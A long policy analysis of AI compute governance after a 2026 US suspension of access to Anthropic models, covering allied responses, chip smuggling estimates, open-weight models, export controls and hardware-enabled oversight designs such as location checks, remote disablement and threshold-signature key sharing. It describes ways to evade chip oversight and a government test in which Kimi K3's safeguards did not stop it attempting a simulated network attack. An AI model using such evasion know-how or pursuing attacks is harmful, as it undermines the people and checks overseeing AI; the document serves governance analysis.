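Britain's response is the easiest to check. On 16 June, when members of the House of Lords asked about the suspension, a minister pointed to the first and third measures in the table, which total £1.6 billion, and said the government was "in touch with the US Government". Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records no new spending in that debate. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) places the latest British announcements at London Tech Week, which coincided with the suspension. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* reports that on 7 July a committee of MPs complained that the government still had no "coherent strategic framework"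 for deciding which technologies Britain should control.

The EU's plans also began before the suspension. The package of 3 June included a new chips act and a law that would rate cloud and AI services at four levels of sovereignty, according to DigiconAsia. The Commission's president had promoted gigafactories, which are very large data centres for AI, in September 2025. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that bidding for them opened seven weeks after the suspension, but Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) traces their legal framework to a regulation adopted at the start of the year. Gupta's *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (2026) reports that the €50 billion fund depends on private investment that the EU cannot compel.

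The suspension may still have helped these plans by winning votes or private investors. Nobody has established that any government increased its budget, changed its general procurement rules or signed with a Chinese supplier because of the suspension. In June the French council thought Europe was doing far too little with public procurement, which could create steady demand for European products.

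A weak response would be proportionate to the loss in June. Suppose a company did work worth 100 a day with Fable 5 and 90 with the older Anthropic model that remained available. Over nineteen days without Fable 5, it would lose 190, about 0.5% of its annual output of 36,500. That could justify a cheap backup contract, but not a new national model. If the company lost all American models for a year and could do work worth only 40 a day without them, it would lose 21,900, about 115 times as much. The speeches make more sense as reactions to that possibility than to the June loss.

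### Requests for guaranteed access

Several governments tried to get the models back by negotiating. Britain spent the weekend after the directive lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, but this close technical cooperation didn't get the country special treatment.

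The EU and the United States discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that would let approved foreign organisations keep access during a restriction. Washington had not committed to one by late June, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron raised the same idea with G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies at Evian on 17 June. Two weeks later Washington lifted the controls for everyone, which removed the immediate need for an agreement. Anthropic mentions no guarantee to any foreign government in its account of how access returned, and it is unclear whether allies obtained one later.

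European researchers disagreed about whether to seek such guarantees or build models at home. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said Europe could not develop models to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A contract alone would have done little in June, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order, but trade threats would at least make such an order more costly for Washington.

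### Why full independence is out of reach

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, broadly agree with Röttger. They cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, according to which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from those two countries. This current lead does not by itself prove that other countries cannot catch up.

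The stronger argument is about cost. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a leading model costs $100 million to train, another country could match it two years later for about $12.5 million, even without cheaper chips. A new leading model would by then cost more than $1.2 billion. A determined country can therefore afford to build a model that was impressive two years ago, even as the cost of reaching the current frontier keeps rising.

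This helps explain a disagreement in the Lords debate. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said a team could train a British model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A useful national model may be possible at that price, but it would probably not replace the one Britain had just lost.

Even the EU is spending on a smaller scale than the leading American companies. The Commission expects each gigafactory to need at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so all seven would need at least €28 billion to €35 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly the same, at nearly $40 billion. By their estimate, Britain is further behind. Its main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

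Data centres also don't end the dependence on American suppliers. Europe would fill its gigafactories with imported chips, and a French data centre running an American company's model would still lose that model under another directive. Running European or open-weight models instead would protect users from an access cut-off, but replacement chips would still require Washington's permission. A government that reacts to losing a hosted model by building data centres may therefore buy more American chips than before. The Center for a New American Security concludes that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

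Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more modest aims. A country could spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to run existing models on machines it controls for government and essential services, and less than $10 million to adapt a model to its own language. They think Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical", because money alone cannot buy a promise of continued access. They acknowledge that they are generalising from one episode, but their cost argument would hold even if Washington never suspended another model.

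### Importers that accepted Washington's terms

Well before the suspension, the United Arab Emirates agreed to American export conditions and to limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework to build a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Its licence exemption of July 2026 depends on the same relationship. Saudi Arabia is taking a similar approach with HUMAIN, a state-backed AI company that plans to invest more than $100 billion.

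Cloud operators in Southeast Asia had less room to bargain. In November 2026 they learned of three new demands within a month:

- On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies.
- Later that month the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule, with new licence requirements for chip exports to the region and for renting computing power to Chinese companies.
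- On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for them.

The 51% threshold is the least certain of these. It applies only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally, according to Stan (2026), *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. If the report is right, an operator that now rents 700 of every 1,000 servers to Chinese companies would need other customers for at least 210 of them under a new contract of the same size. An unwritten rule is also hard to plan around, because operators can't check its wording and Nvidia can change it without notice.

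The Commerce Department's rule could reduce the operators' income in a similar way, because many Chinese developers rent computing power abroad that they cannot buy at home. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the rule into law. A law would be harder for a later administration to remove, but might also give operators the stable terms they lacked under the Diffusion Rule.

Richard Rudometkin, the sales executive at the American reseller with a Malaysian hub, told Martin that the rule put "honest customers" who had already passed screening through another layer of checks. He could not yet say whether it would reduce business or only slow it down. He was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence to win approvals for chips, not because he welcomed the tool itself.

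### Trust or lack of choice

Accepting a supplier's conditions is weak evidence of trust. Suppose an operator would earn 10 a year with Nvidia's chips if there were no conditions, and 4 with the best alternative. Accepting the conditions costs it 3, through tracking and lost Chinese customers, so it would earn 7. An operator that fully trusts Washington will accept, because 7 is more than 4. An operator that sees a 20% chance each year of being cut off and earning nothing will also accept, because it would still earn 5.6 on average. It would switch to the alternative only if it put that chance above about 43%.

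What importers do after accepting a supplier's terms is a better sign of whether they trust it. An importer that trusts its supplier has little reason to pay for a fallback, so looking for one suggests that it accepted for lack of a better option. The UAE accepted American terms but also backs its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. Britain asked Washington for access while setting aside up to £400 million to buy new types of AI chips, hoping to support British designers. Both seem to rely on American suppliers more because they lack a good alternative than because they feel safe, though each also wants an AI industry for its own sake.

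It is too early to tell for the cloud operators. They had only weeks to respond to the November rule, and few could have replaced Nvidia's chips in that time. Their next large orders will be more informative, especially in countries where Huawei or another non-American supplier can offer enough chips of similar quality. An operator that chose tracked American chips over equally priced alternatives would give much better evidence of trust than one that signed because it had no other supplier.

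## When hedging weakens compute governance, and when it does not

How much oversight a supplier loses when importers hedge depends on which hedge they choose and on what the oversight is meant to achieve. American officials could not track a cloud operator's new machines if it switched from tracked Nvidia chips to Huawei's, but they could still follow the sales records if it stockpiled Nvidia chips instead.

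### Stockpiles

Chips stockpiled before licensing blocks like Petrie's become standard will never have them, because the blocks are built into the hardware. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already has a gap of this kind, because it cannot check the integrity of Hopper chips. Location checks are less of a problem, because a firmware update can add them to some older chips if the owner installs it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) lists such legacy hardware among the problems that any chip-based oversight system has to solve.

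Some stockpiles would exist to avoid oversight. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. States that expect a global ban on training powerful models might buy chips early, so that they still have unmonitored computing power when the ban begins. They might also refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres.

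A stockpile of chips is a poor economic hedge because old chips fall behind the best new ones, but it can still do harm. If, every eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a given model, a stockpile with an eighth of the computing power needed today will be large enough in two years.

### Other suppliers and domestic chips

Chips that an importer buys from Huawei fall outside any verification scheme that American law imposes on exports. Washington gets no location data on those chips and loses some of its ability to influence the buyer by offering or refusing more American chips. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will have the most influence over the rules for using it. Egan also warns that relying too heavily on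 restrictions could alienate allies and encourage supply chains beyond American control.

However, oversight can remain effective even when American influence declines. Many customers that stopped buying American nuclear fuel moved to suppliers that later required similar inspections. Some evidence also remains available whoever makes the chips. Barnett suggests using satellite images, studies of power infrastructure and supply-chain records to check whether chips have gone to hidden sites. These methods can help find a large data centre, but they reveal much less about what its chips are computing.

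If an importing state starts producing its own chips, its government can count the chips that leave domestic factories and decide which security features they must have. Its oversight may therefore improve even as foreign governments lose theirs.

Foreign suppliers keep some influence if a country's chip factories still need their machines and memory. Barnett notes that only a handful of firms make high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the United States and China depend on foreign lithography and Taiwanese factories. Outsiders can also use memory sales to estimate production. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and a country can obtain only 4 million stacks, it can finish at most 500,000 chips, whatever its factories report.

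Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips at a few factories than to find chips that buyers already have. A new factory whose government cooperates may therefore weaken oversight less than the same number of chips scattered among hundreds of owners. Barnett would allow exports of chip-making machines only to places likely to accept future verification. This would keep production concentrated, but it would also mean refusing to sell to other places, and earlier refusals helped China's chipmakers gain customers.

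### Open-weight models

An importer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines no longer has to worry about losing access to it. But the provider of a hosted model can watch for dangerous requests and close accounts. Customers who run their own copies are not subject to this oversight, and they can also remove the model's safeguards.

The models available this way are already capable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. The test included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

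Open-weight models take far fewer chips to run than to train. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run. Rules for large clusters can therefore prevent someone from training a new model while barely affecting the use of an existing one. An importer that adopts an open-weight model may escape much more oversight than one would expect from how few chips it has.

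Gomes argues that restricting these models could make matters worse unless users have a supervised alternative, because without one they would move from auditable services to unapproved tools, offshore providers and smuggled hardware. Gomes cites chip smuggling as evidence, but smuggling shows only that some buyers evade restrictions, and many of them might have rejected a supervised service too.

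Gomes would keep the models available and build the checks into the chips, for example by limiting how much computing a chip can do without proof of what it is running. Oversight would then depend more on controls inside the hardware, where importers most fear being shut down remotely. The checks would also not cover older chips, and a few of those are enough to run a model.

Hedging with open-weight models also depends on governments. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in July 2026, American technology companies and founders publicly defended open models after reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise importers to keep their own copies of the models and the machines to run them, because a government could still block the websites that distribute new releases.

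### Smuggled chips

Smuggling damages oversight more directly than the other hedges do, because both buyer and seller want to hide where the chips are. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the central estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

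Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives higher figures and compares them with CNAS's and an estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table shows each central estimate, with its 90% range in brackets. The last column converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
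| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Starts from CNAS's figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The three estimates are also not independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their computing power tripled because many of the later chips were newer models.

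Trade records also suggest that smuggling is substantial. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, so the gap of more than $3 billion does not prove smuggling.

Being denied chips explains this demand much better than fear of having them disabled. According to CNAS, Chinese buyers want Nvidia's banned chips because they perform better than the legal ones, are more plentiful and have more mature software. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 for which the hardware was known, only two had used Chinese chips for training. The timing of the smuggling also supports this explanation. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion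 of AI chips between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking the H20. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen, at least initially, when Washington lifted the block.

Remote disablement would make a smuggled chip less valuable. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. Suppose a buyer would pay $50,000 for a chip that cost the smuggler $25,000 and should last four years. If the chip needs a licence and will stop after six months, the buyer would get only an eighth of the expected use, worth about $6,250, and the smuggler would lose money. A location check would not lower the chip's value in this way, because the chip would keep running. The check could still help investigators find out which chips are missing and who sold them, which is why CNAS recommends it.

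A shutdown power could therefore drive honest importers away and still reduce smuggling. But any reduction would be slow, because smugglers could keep selling older chips that lack the mechanism, and those chips would become more valuable.

### What a coverage figure can hide

To compare these gains and losses, suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and a supplier state oversees 90 of them. The supplier introduces a shutdown power, and importers holding 20 of the overseen units leave but can obtain only 12 units elsewhere. Later, the supplier trusts its new checks enough to allow 15 extra units of exports, as supporters of conditional export controls hope.

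| Stage | Overseen | Outside oversight | Total | Share overseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shutdown power | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| After importers leave | 70 | 22 | 92 | 76% |
| After the extra exports | 85 | 22 | 107 | 79% |

The extra exports raise the share under oversight from 76% to 79%, but the 22 units outside oversight remain outside it. The supplier may still consider the policy a success. It oversees 85 units at the end, down from 90 at the start, but if the shutdown power makes oversight of each unit a quarter more valuable, those 85 are worth as much to the supplier as 106 were before.

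These figures don't show whether anyone outside can train a dangerous model. Suppose that would take 8 units under one owner's control. If eleven outside owners hold 2 units each, none can do it alone. But a single state that buys all 12 replacement units can, even though every number in the table stays the same.

The answer also changes as training becomes more efficient. Once the requirement falls from 8 units to 2, each of the eleven owners can train the model. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, the fall from 8 to 2 would take about four to fifteen months. Owners could also pool their chips if they learned to train one model across distant sites.

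Barnett worries more about the number of chips outside oversight than about their share of the total. The paper describes an international agreement under which states would ban training runs above a certain size and move all large clusters into monitored data centres. The agreement could fail if enough untracked chips remained for one large run, even if inspectors could see nearly all the others.

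The smuggling estimates show how large that number can be. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is only about 3% of the world's computing power, but more than six times the 100,000 GPUs at the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. The chips belong to many different buyers, so nobody could immediately use them all together. Barnett considers wide proliferation hard to reverse and thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. He therefore recommends acting early.

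Two of Barnett's recommendations would make chips easier to track but could also provoke the hedging that the paper warns about. The first would require the next generation of chips to prove their location in order to function, which is a form of remote disablement. Announcing this requirement could also start a rush for older chips. The second would have governments limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, which would leave those customers exposed to a cut-off.

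Most importers have too few chips for their hedging to matter much on Barnett's test. According to Epoch AI data cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. A small country with a few thousand Huawei chips could not train a frontier model today. But Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and such a country could already run a dangerous model trained by someone else.

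The share of compute under oversight is a more useful measure when governments have less demanding aims. A rule that requires companies to report safety tests still does some good if a tenth of the companies escape it. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring matters less for rules based on legal liability or company reports.

### Joint oversight by several suppliers

Some analysts think a world with several suppliers could be safer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that an AI system is harder to "circumvent, corrupt or collapse" when no one controls every layer. At present, controls work only as long as Washington or Beijing chooses to maintain them. Chatham House wants like-minded countries to spread their digital infrastructure among themselves and agree on common controls over training, model use and cloud access.

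Importers might see joint oversight as more legitimate because no single government could use it for its own purposes. The suppliers would also have to accept checks on their own chips, which an importer cannot demand from a monopolist. Gomes proposes a multilateral institution that would function similarly to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

More suppliers also make agreement harder. Going from two suppliers to five raises the number of relationships to settle from one to ten, and any supplier that refuses to join can sell to buyers who dislike the rules. Barnett thinks an agreement is plausible now because the United States and China dominate AI and could each bring in their allies. Chatham House warns that separate national rules leave gaps people can exploit. Additional suppliers therefore help only if they agree on rules, and nuclear exporters took eighteen years after India's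 test to agree on full inspection.

Rivals can sometimes agree to intrusive checks. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The United States and China have taken a much smaller step on AI. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced systems, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Neither arrangement gives one country access to the other's chips.

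### China's own power over customers

An importer that turns from American technology to Chinese technology still has a supplier that can cut it off. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

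China's proposed export bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, or with certain world-leading abilities. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 exceeds that size. The proposals also include design technology for some AI and memory chips, which could make it harder for an importer to build its own chips with Chinese help.

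The rules would treat a model differently depending on where it runs. 谢 and 黄 (2026) relay the commerce ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as a controlled export, while using it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. Beijing could therefore refuse the arrangement that gives an importer the most independence, while still allowing access that a Chinese company can end by closing an account.

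The exemptions leave importers considerable room to keep using Chinese models. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so nobody would need a licence for model files that developers have already released. New open-source releases would get almost automatic approval, but Beijing could later withdraw that for future models. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

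One part of the system, registration, is already in force. Until the final rules take effect, MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, naming the recipient and destination and describing the intended use. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. The Chinese government thus learns who is receiving Chinese AI technology, much as the US government wants to know who has American chips.

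Buying from both countries would change an importer's risk without removing it. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of cutting the importer off in any year. If the importer depends on one of them, it has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it divides its purchases evenly, that chance falls to 1%, but it has an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is the same. Splitting is better if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half, as it would be for a hospital system that can keep its essential services running on half its computers.

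China's draft export controls could also preserve some oversight of importers that leave American suppliers. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, and the commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Washington has similar worries about AI and cyberattacks, so an importer that changed suppliers might face some of the same limits. But the draft regulates what technology leaves China, so it would not give Washington or an international inspector information about where an importer's Chinese chips are or what they are being used to train.

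## Designs and guarantees that could reduce the backlash

An importer that replaces American suppliers with Chinese ones still depends on a foreign government's restraint. A third position holds that importers react mainly to who holds a shutdown power and on what terms. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because disablement puts one state in charge of other states' computers. If so, a supplier state could keep much of its oversight by giving up or sharing the powers that let it coerce importers. A Malaysian cloud operator might accept chips that report which country they are in but can't be disabled remotely, or chips with a shutdown switch that the US government couldn't use alone.

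Each of these limits costs the supplier some enforcement, and it will reduce hedging only if importers believe it.

### Location reports without a switch

A chip that reports its location but has no off switch addresses the fear of remote shutdown. The supplier can still learn that a chip has moved, but can respond only as it would today, by prosecuting smugglers or refusing further sales.

A chip that reports its location can differ little in design from one that enforces location limits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes both. A reporting chip measures how long a landmark server takes to reply and signs a statement of the chip's location. An enforcing chip restricts itself if it cannot confirm that it is in a permitted location, so whoever runs the server could disable a chip by ignoring its messages. The paper suggests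 two protections. The chip could contact the server anonymously, which would make it hard to single out one owner, although the operator could still ignore every anonymous message. The chip could also accept replies from several states' servers. If a reply from an American, Japanese or Malaysian server were enough, all three governments would have to refuse before the chip stopped.

A chip could also work out its own position and report only that it is inside a permitted area, which would help a government hide which data centre its armed forces use.

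An importer can partly test a supplier's promise that its chips have no shutdown switch by disconnecting a few of them from the network for a year. If they keep working, they probably have no region lock or licence that expires within that time. The test would not reveal a dormant shutdown function that someone could trigger later. It also wouldn't have satisfied the Chinese regulator that treated a bill on location tracking as a reason to suspect remote shutdown.

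Monitoring equipment can also sit outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a short fingerprint of the data entering and leaving an AI cluster. An inspector could later check whether the owner's records match the fingerprints. The device would use optical splitters and other commercial hardware. By the paper's estimate, it could handle a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sending out about 40 gigabytes a second. The complete system is still a concept. The advantage for an importer is that the chips would need no new component from the supplier.

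### Code that the importer can inspect

Customers can read the Fleet Intelligence agent's code and save a sample of its output, which addresses the fear that it gathers more data than Nvidia admits. Nvidia gives up little by allowing this except the ability to collect data secretly. But neither the code nor the output shows what the firmware does, and Nvidia runs the integrity check itself, so customers have to rely on the manufacturer for the result.

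An independent audit would let experts whom the importer trusts read the firmware and confirm that the chips run that exact version. Britain tried this with Huawei's telecoms equipment. From 2010 a centre funded by Huawei examined the company's code for the British authorities. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read matched the code in use. Two years later Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks, after American sanctions forced the company to change its chip supply. The audits had usefully exposed poor engineering, but inspectors could not assess equipment that Huawei had yet to build.

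Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want rival states to review a security design together and make its designers justify every choice. They worry about weaknesses too subtle to find afterwards, and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted some in two American encryption standards. They would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If a share *p* of devices goes to testing and *n* of them contain a hidden change, the chance of testing at least one altered device is

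1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one in every thousand devices is tested, the chance of testing at least one altered device is about 10% when 100 have been altered, 63% when 1,000 have, and 99% when 5,000 have. Sampling works well against changes to many chips, provided the testers can recognise them. It fails if the shutdown switch is part of the approved design, because every sample will match that design.

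States that cannot agree on one design could put two security processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could secretly make the device misbehave. Aarne and Petrie expect the second processor to add perhaps 5% to the cost. But either bloc might still be able to lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong output, so this design suits states that fear spying more than shutdown.

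### Long licences and narrow triggers

If remote disablement uses expiring licences, the issuer can make them less threatening by renewing them early. A 12-month licence renewed every month leaves the importer at least 11 months to prepare if renewals stop. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install new firmware about every three months, which would leave much less time.

A longer licence also helps smugglers. In the earlier example, a buyer would pay $50,000 for four years' use of a smuggled chip that cost the smuggler $25,000. With a year left on its licence, the chip would be worth about $12,500 to the buyer, so the smuggler would lose money. With two years left, the smuggler would break even. In this example, the supplier could offer importers well over a year's notice and still make smuggling unprofitable.

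Advance notice reduces hedging by reducing the loss from a shutdown. In the earlier calculation, a loss of 8 made domestic production worthwhile once the annual chance of disablement passed 21%. If a year's notice cut the loss to 5, that threshold would rise to 33%.

A chip could also keep some functions after its licence expires. Ansari describes one scheme that would leave it with 1% of its normal performance, which would be of little use to a hospital. Petrie and colleagues suggest a more useful minimum, under which small clusters could always run anything and larger ones could always run certain approved models. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic system during a dispute. However, the supplier would permanently give up control over those uses, even if someone later discovered that an approved model was dangerous.

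Restricting shutdowns to a narrow trigger built into every chip addresses the fear that a government will single out one customer. For example, every chip might be designed to block training runs above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test. But such a rule can cover only what the chip can measure. A chip cannot detect whether someone is looking for software flaws to fix them or to exploit them, and much of the dispute behind the June 2026 suspension was about that distinction.

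The narrowest trigger in the proposal is opening the chip's sealed enclosure. A separate circuit then erases the chip's secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. Nobody could activate that circuit remotely, so the supplier would have no way to stop a smuggled chip that nobody had opened.

### Requiring several states to agree

A supplier could also keep the switch but share control of it. A threshold signature lets a group approve a message only if enough of its members take part. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, it works like this:

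1. The keyholders jointly create a signing key, and each receives one share of it. No one ever has the whole key.
2. Someone proposes a message, such as a licence for a particular group of chips.
3. Each keyholder that agrees uses its share to produce a partial signature.
4. Any three partial signatures combine into one complete signature, which the chip checks against a single public key.

In a common version of the method, each share is a point on a parabola, and the secret key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Three keyholders have enough information to sign because three points determine a parabola. Two keyholders learn nothing about the key, since infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points.

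Suppose each of the five would misuse its share with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least three do so is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If *p* is 0.1, misuse succeeds with probability 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. The same formula gives the chance that a proper request succeeds. If each keyholder would approve one with probability 0.9, at least three approve 99.1% of the time. Other thresholds protect better against one kind of failure and worse against the other:

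| Signatures needed out of five | Misuse succeeds | Proper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

The assumption of independence fails when keyholders are allies. If two of the five always act together, the chance of misuse with a threshold of three rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. If three always act together, it returns to 10%, because those three can meet the threshold on their own. An importer that distrusts Washington would gain little from a scheme in which the United States and two close allies held three of the five shares.

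The designers also have to decide what the signatures authorise. If they authorise licence renewals, keyholders shut down a chip by refusing to sign. If renewal needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chip. With five keyholders, any one government can cause a shutdown if all must sign, while all five must refuse if one signature is enough. Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature rule for major states, so that disabling anyone's chips would take a consensus.

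Under a three-of-five rule, the chip stops if any three keyholders refuse to sign or miss the deadline. If each has a 90% chance of signing on time, about 0.9% of renewals fail. With monthly renewals, the chance of at least one failure in a year is almost 10%. A grace period is therefore needed even if every government acts in good faith.

Shared control of important keys already exists elsewhere. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, needs at least three of seven designated people at a secure site to use its main signing key. In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed one use of the key by several days. ICANN's keyholders are individuals doing a technical job, but governments would have political reasons to refuse to take part. Ansari rates joint control of AI training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled who would hold the keys and what would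 happen if a keyholder did not respond.

Small importers may not get a key. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to hold most of the keys, with smaller states perhaps sharing one. They also warn that a voting majority could adopt rules that slow the chips or models used mainly by one country.

### The state of flexHEG

The most detailed plan for joint control is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned Petrie and Aarne's reports on it. The plan would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that can monitor all the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip. Ideally, the processor's design would be open source so that any government could examine it. The processor could prove a limited claim, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to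 train, without revealing the model.

Governments could use flexHEG only to verify such claims, or also to enforce rules. For enforcement, Aarne and Petrie propose that every approving state would have to sign any new rule. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority could extend it, so that one state could not shut down everyone's chips by blocking an agreement.

One argument is that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. If one state is caught cheating, the others can respond at once because their own chips don't restrict them. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly learns to bypass them could race ahead while the others remain restricted. This supports separating oversight from disablement, although the argument is about rival powers, not importers that fear their supplier.

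Progress on flexHEG has been slower than its supporters hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that a well-organised research effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still described flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, and noted that nobody had published how much the guarantee processor would slow a chip's traffic. Early versions might rely on modified network cards, seals and cameras.

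The design also lets states that can make their own chips leave the arrangement by gradually returning to chips without the guarantee processor. Most importers do not have this option, so they would depend more on the written rules.

### Treaties, notice and compensation

Chip design cannot prevent a supplier from refusing new sales or closing an account. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. They point out that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

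An access treaty could list the reasons for which the supplier state may cut off a partner, and require consultation and a notice period in all but the most urgent cases. The supplier would give up speed and surprise. The exception for urgent cases is the difficult part. Trade rules usually let governments restrict exports to protect essential security interests, and the June directive cited national security without giving details, so a treaty with the same broad exception would have changed little. Requiring the supplier to show its evidence to a joint panel within a few days would protect importers better, but the supplier would have to share secrets.

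Compensation would make a cut-off more expensive for the supplier and less harmful to the importer. If a treaty covered half the importer's loss in the earlier example, reducing it from 8 to 4, domestic production would be worthwhile only if the annual chance of disablement exceeded 42%. The importer would still have to collect the money. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia refused to pay. A supplier's deposit with a neutral bank would be more convincing than a promise to pay later.

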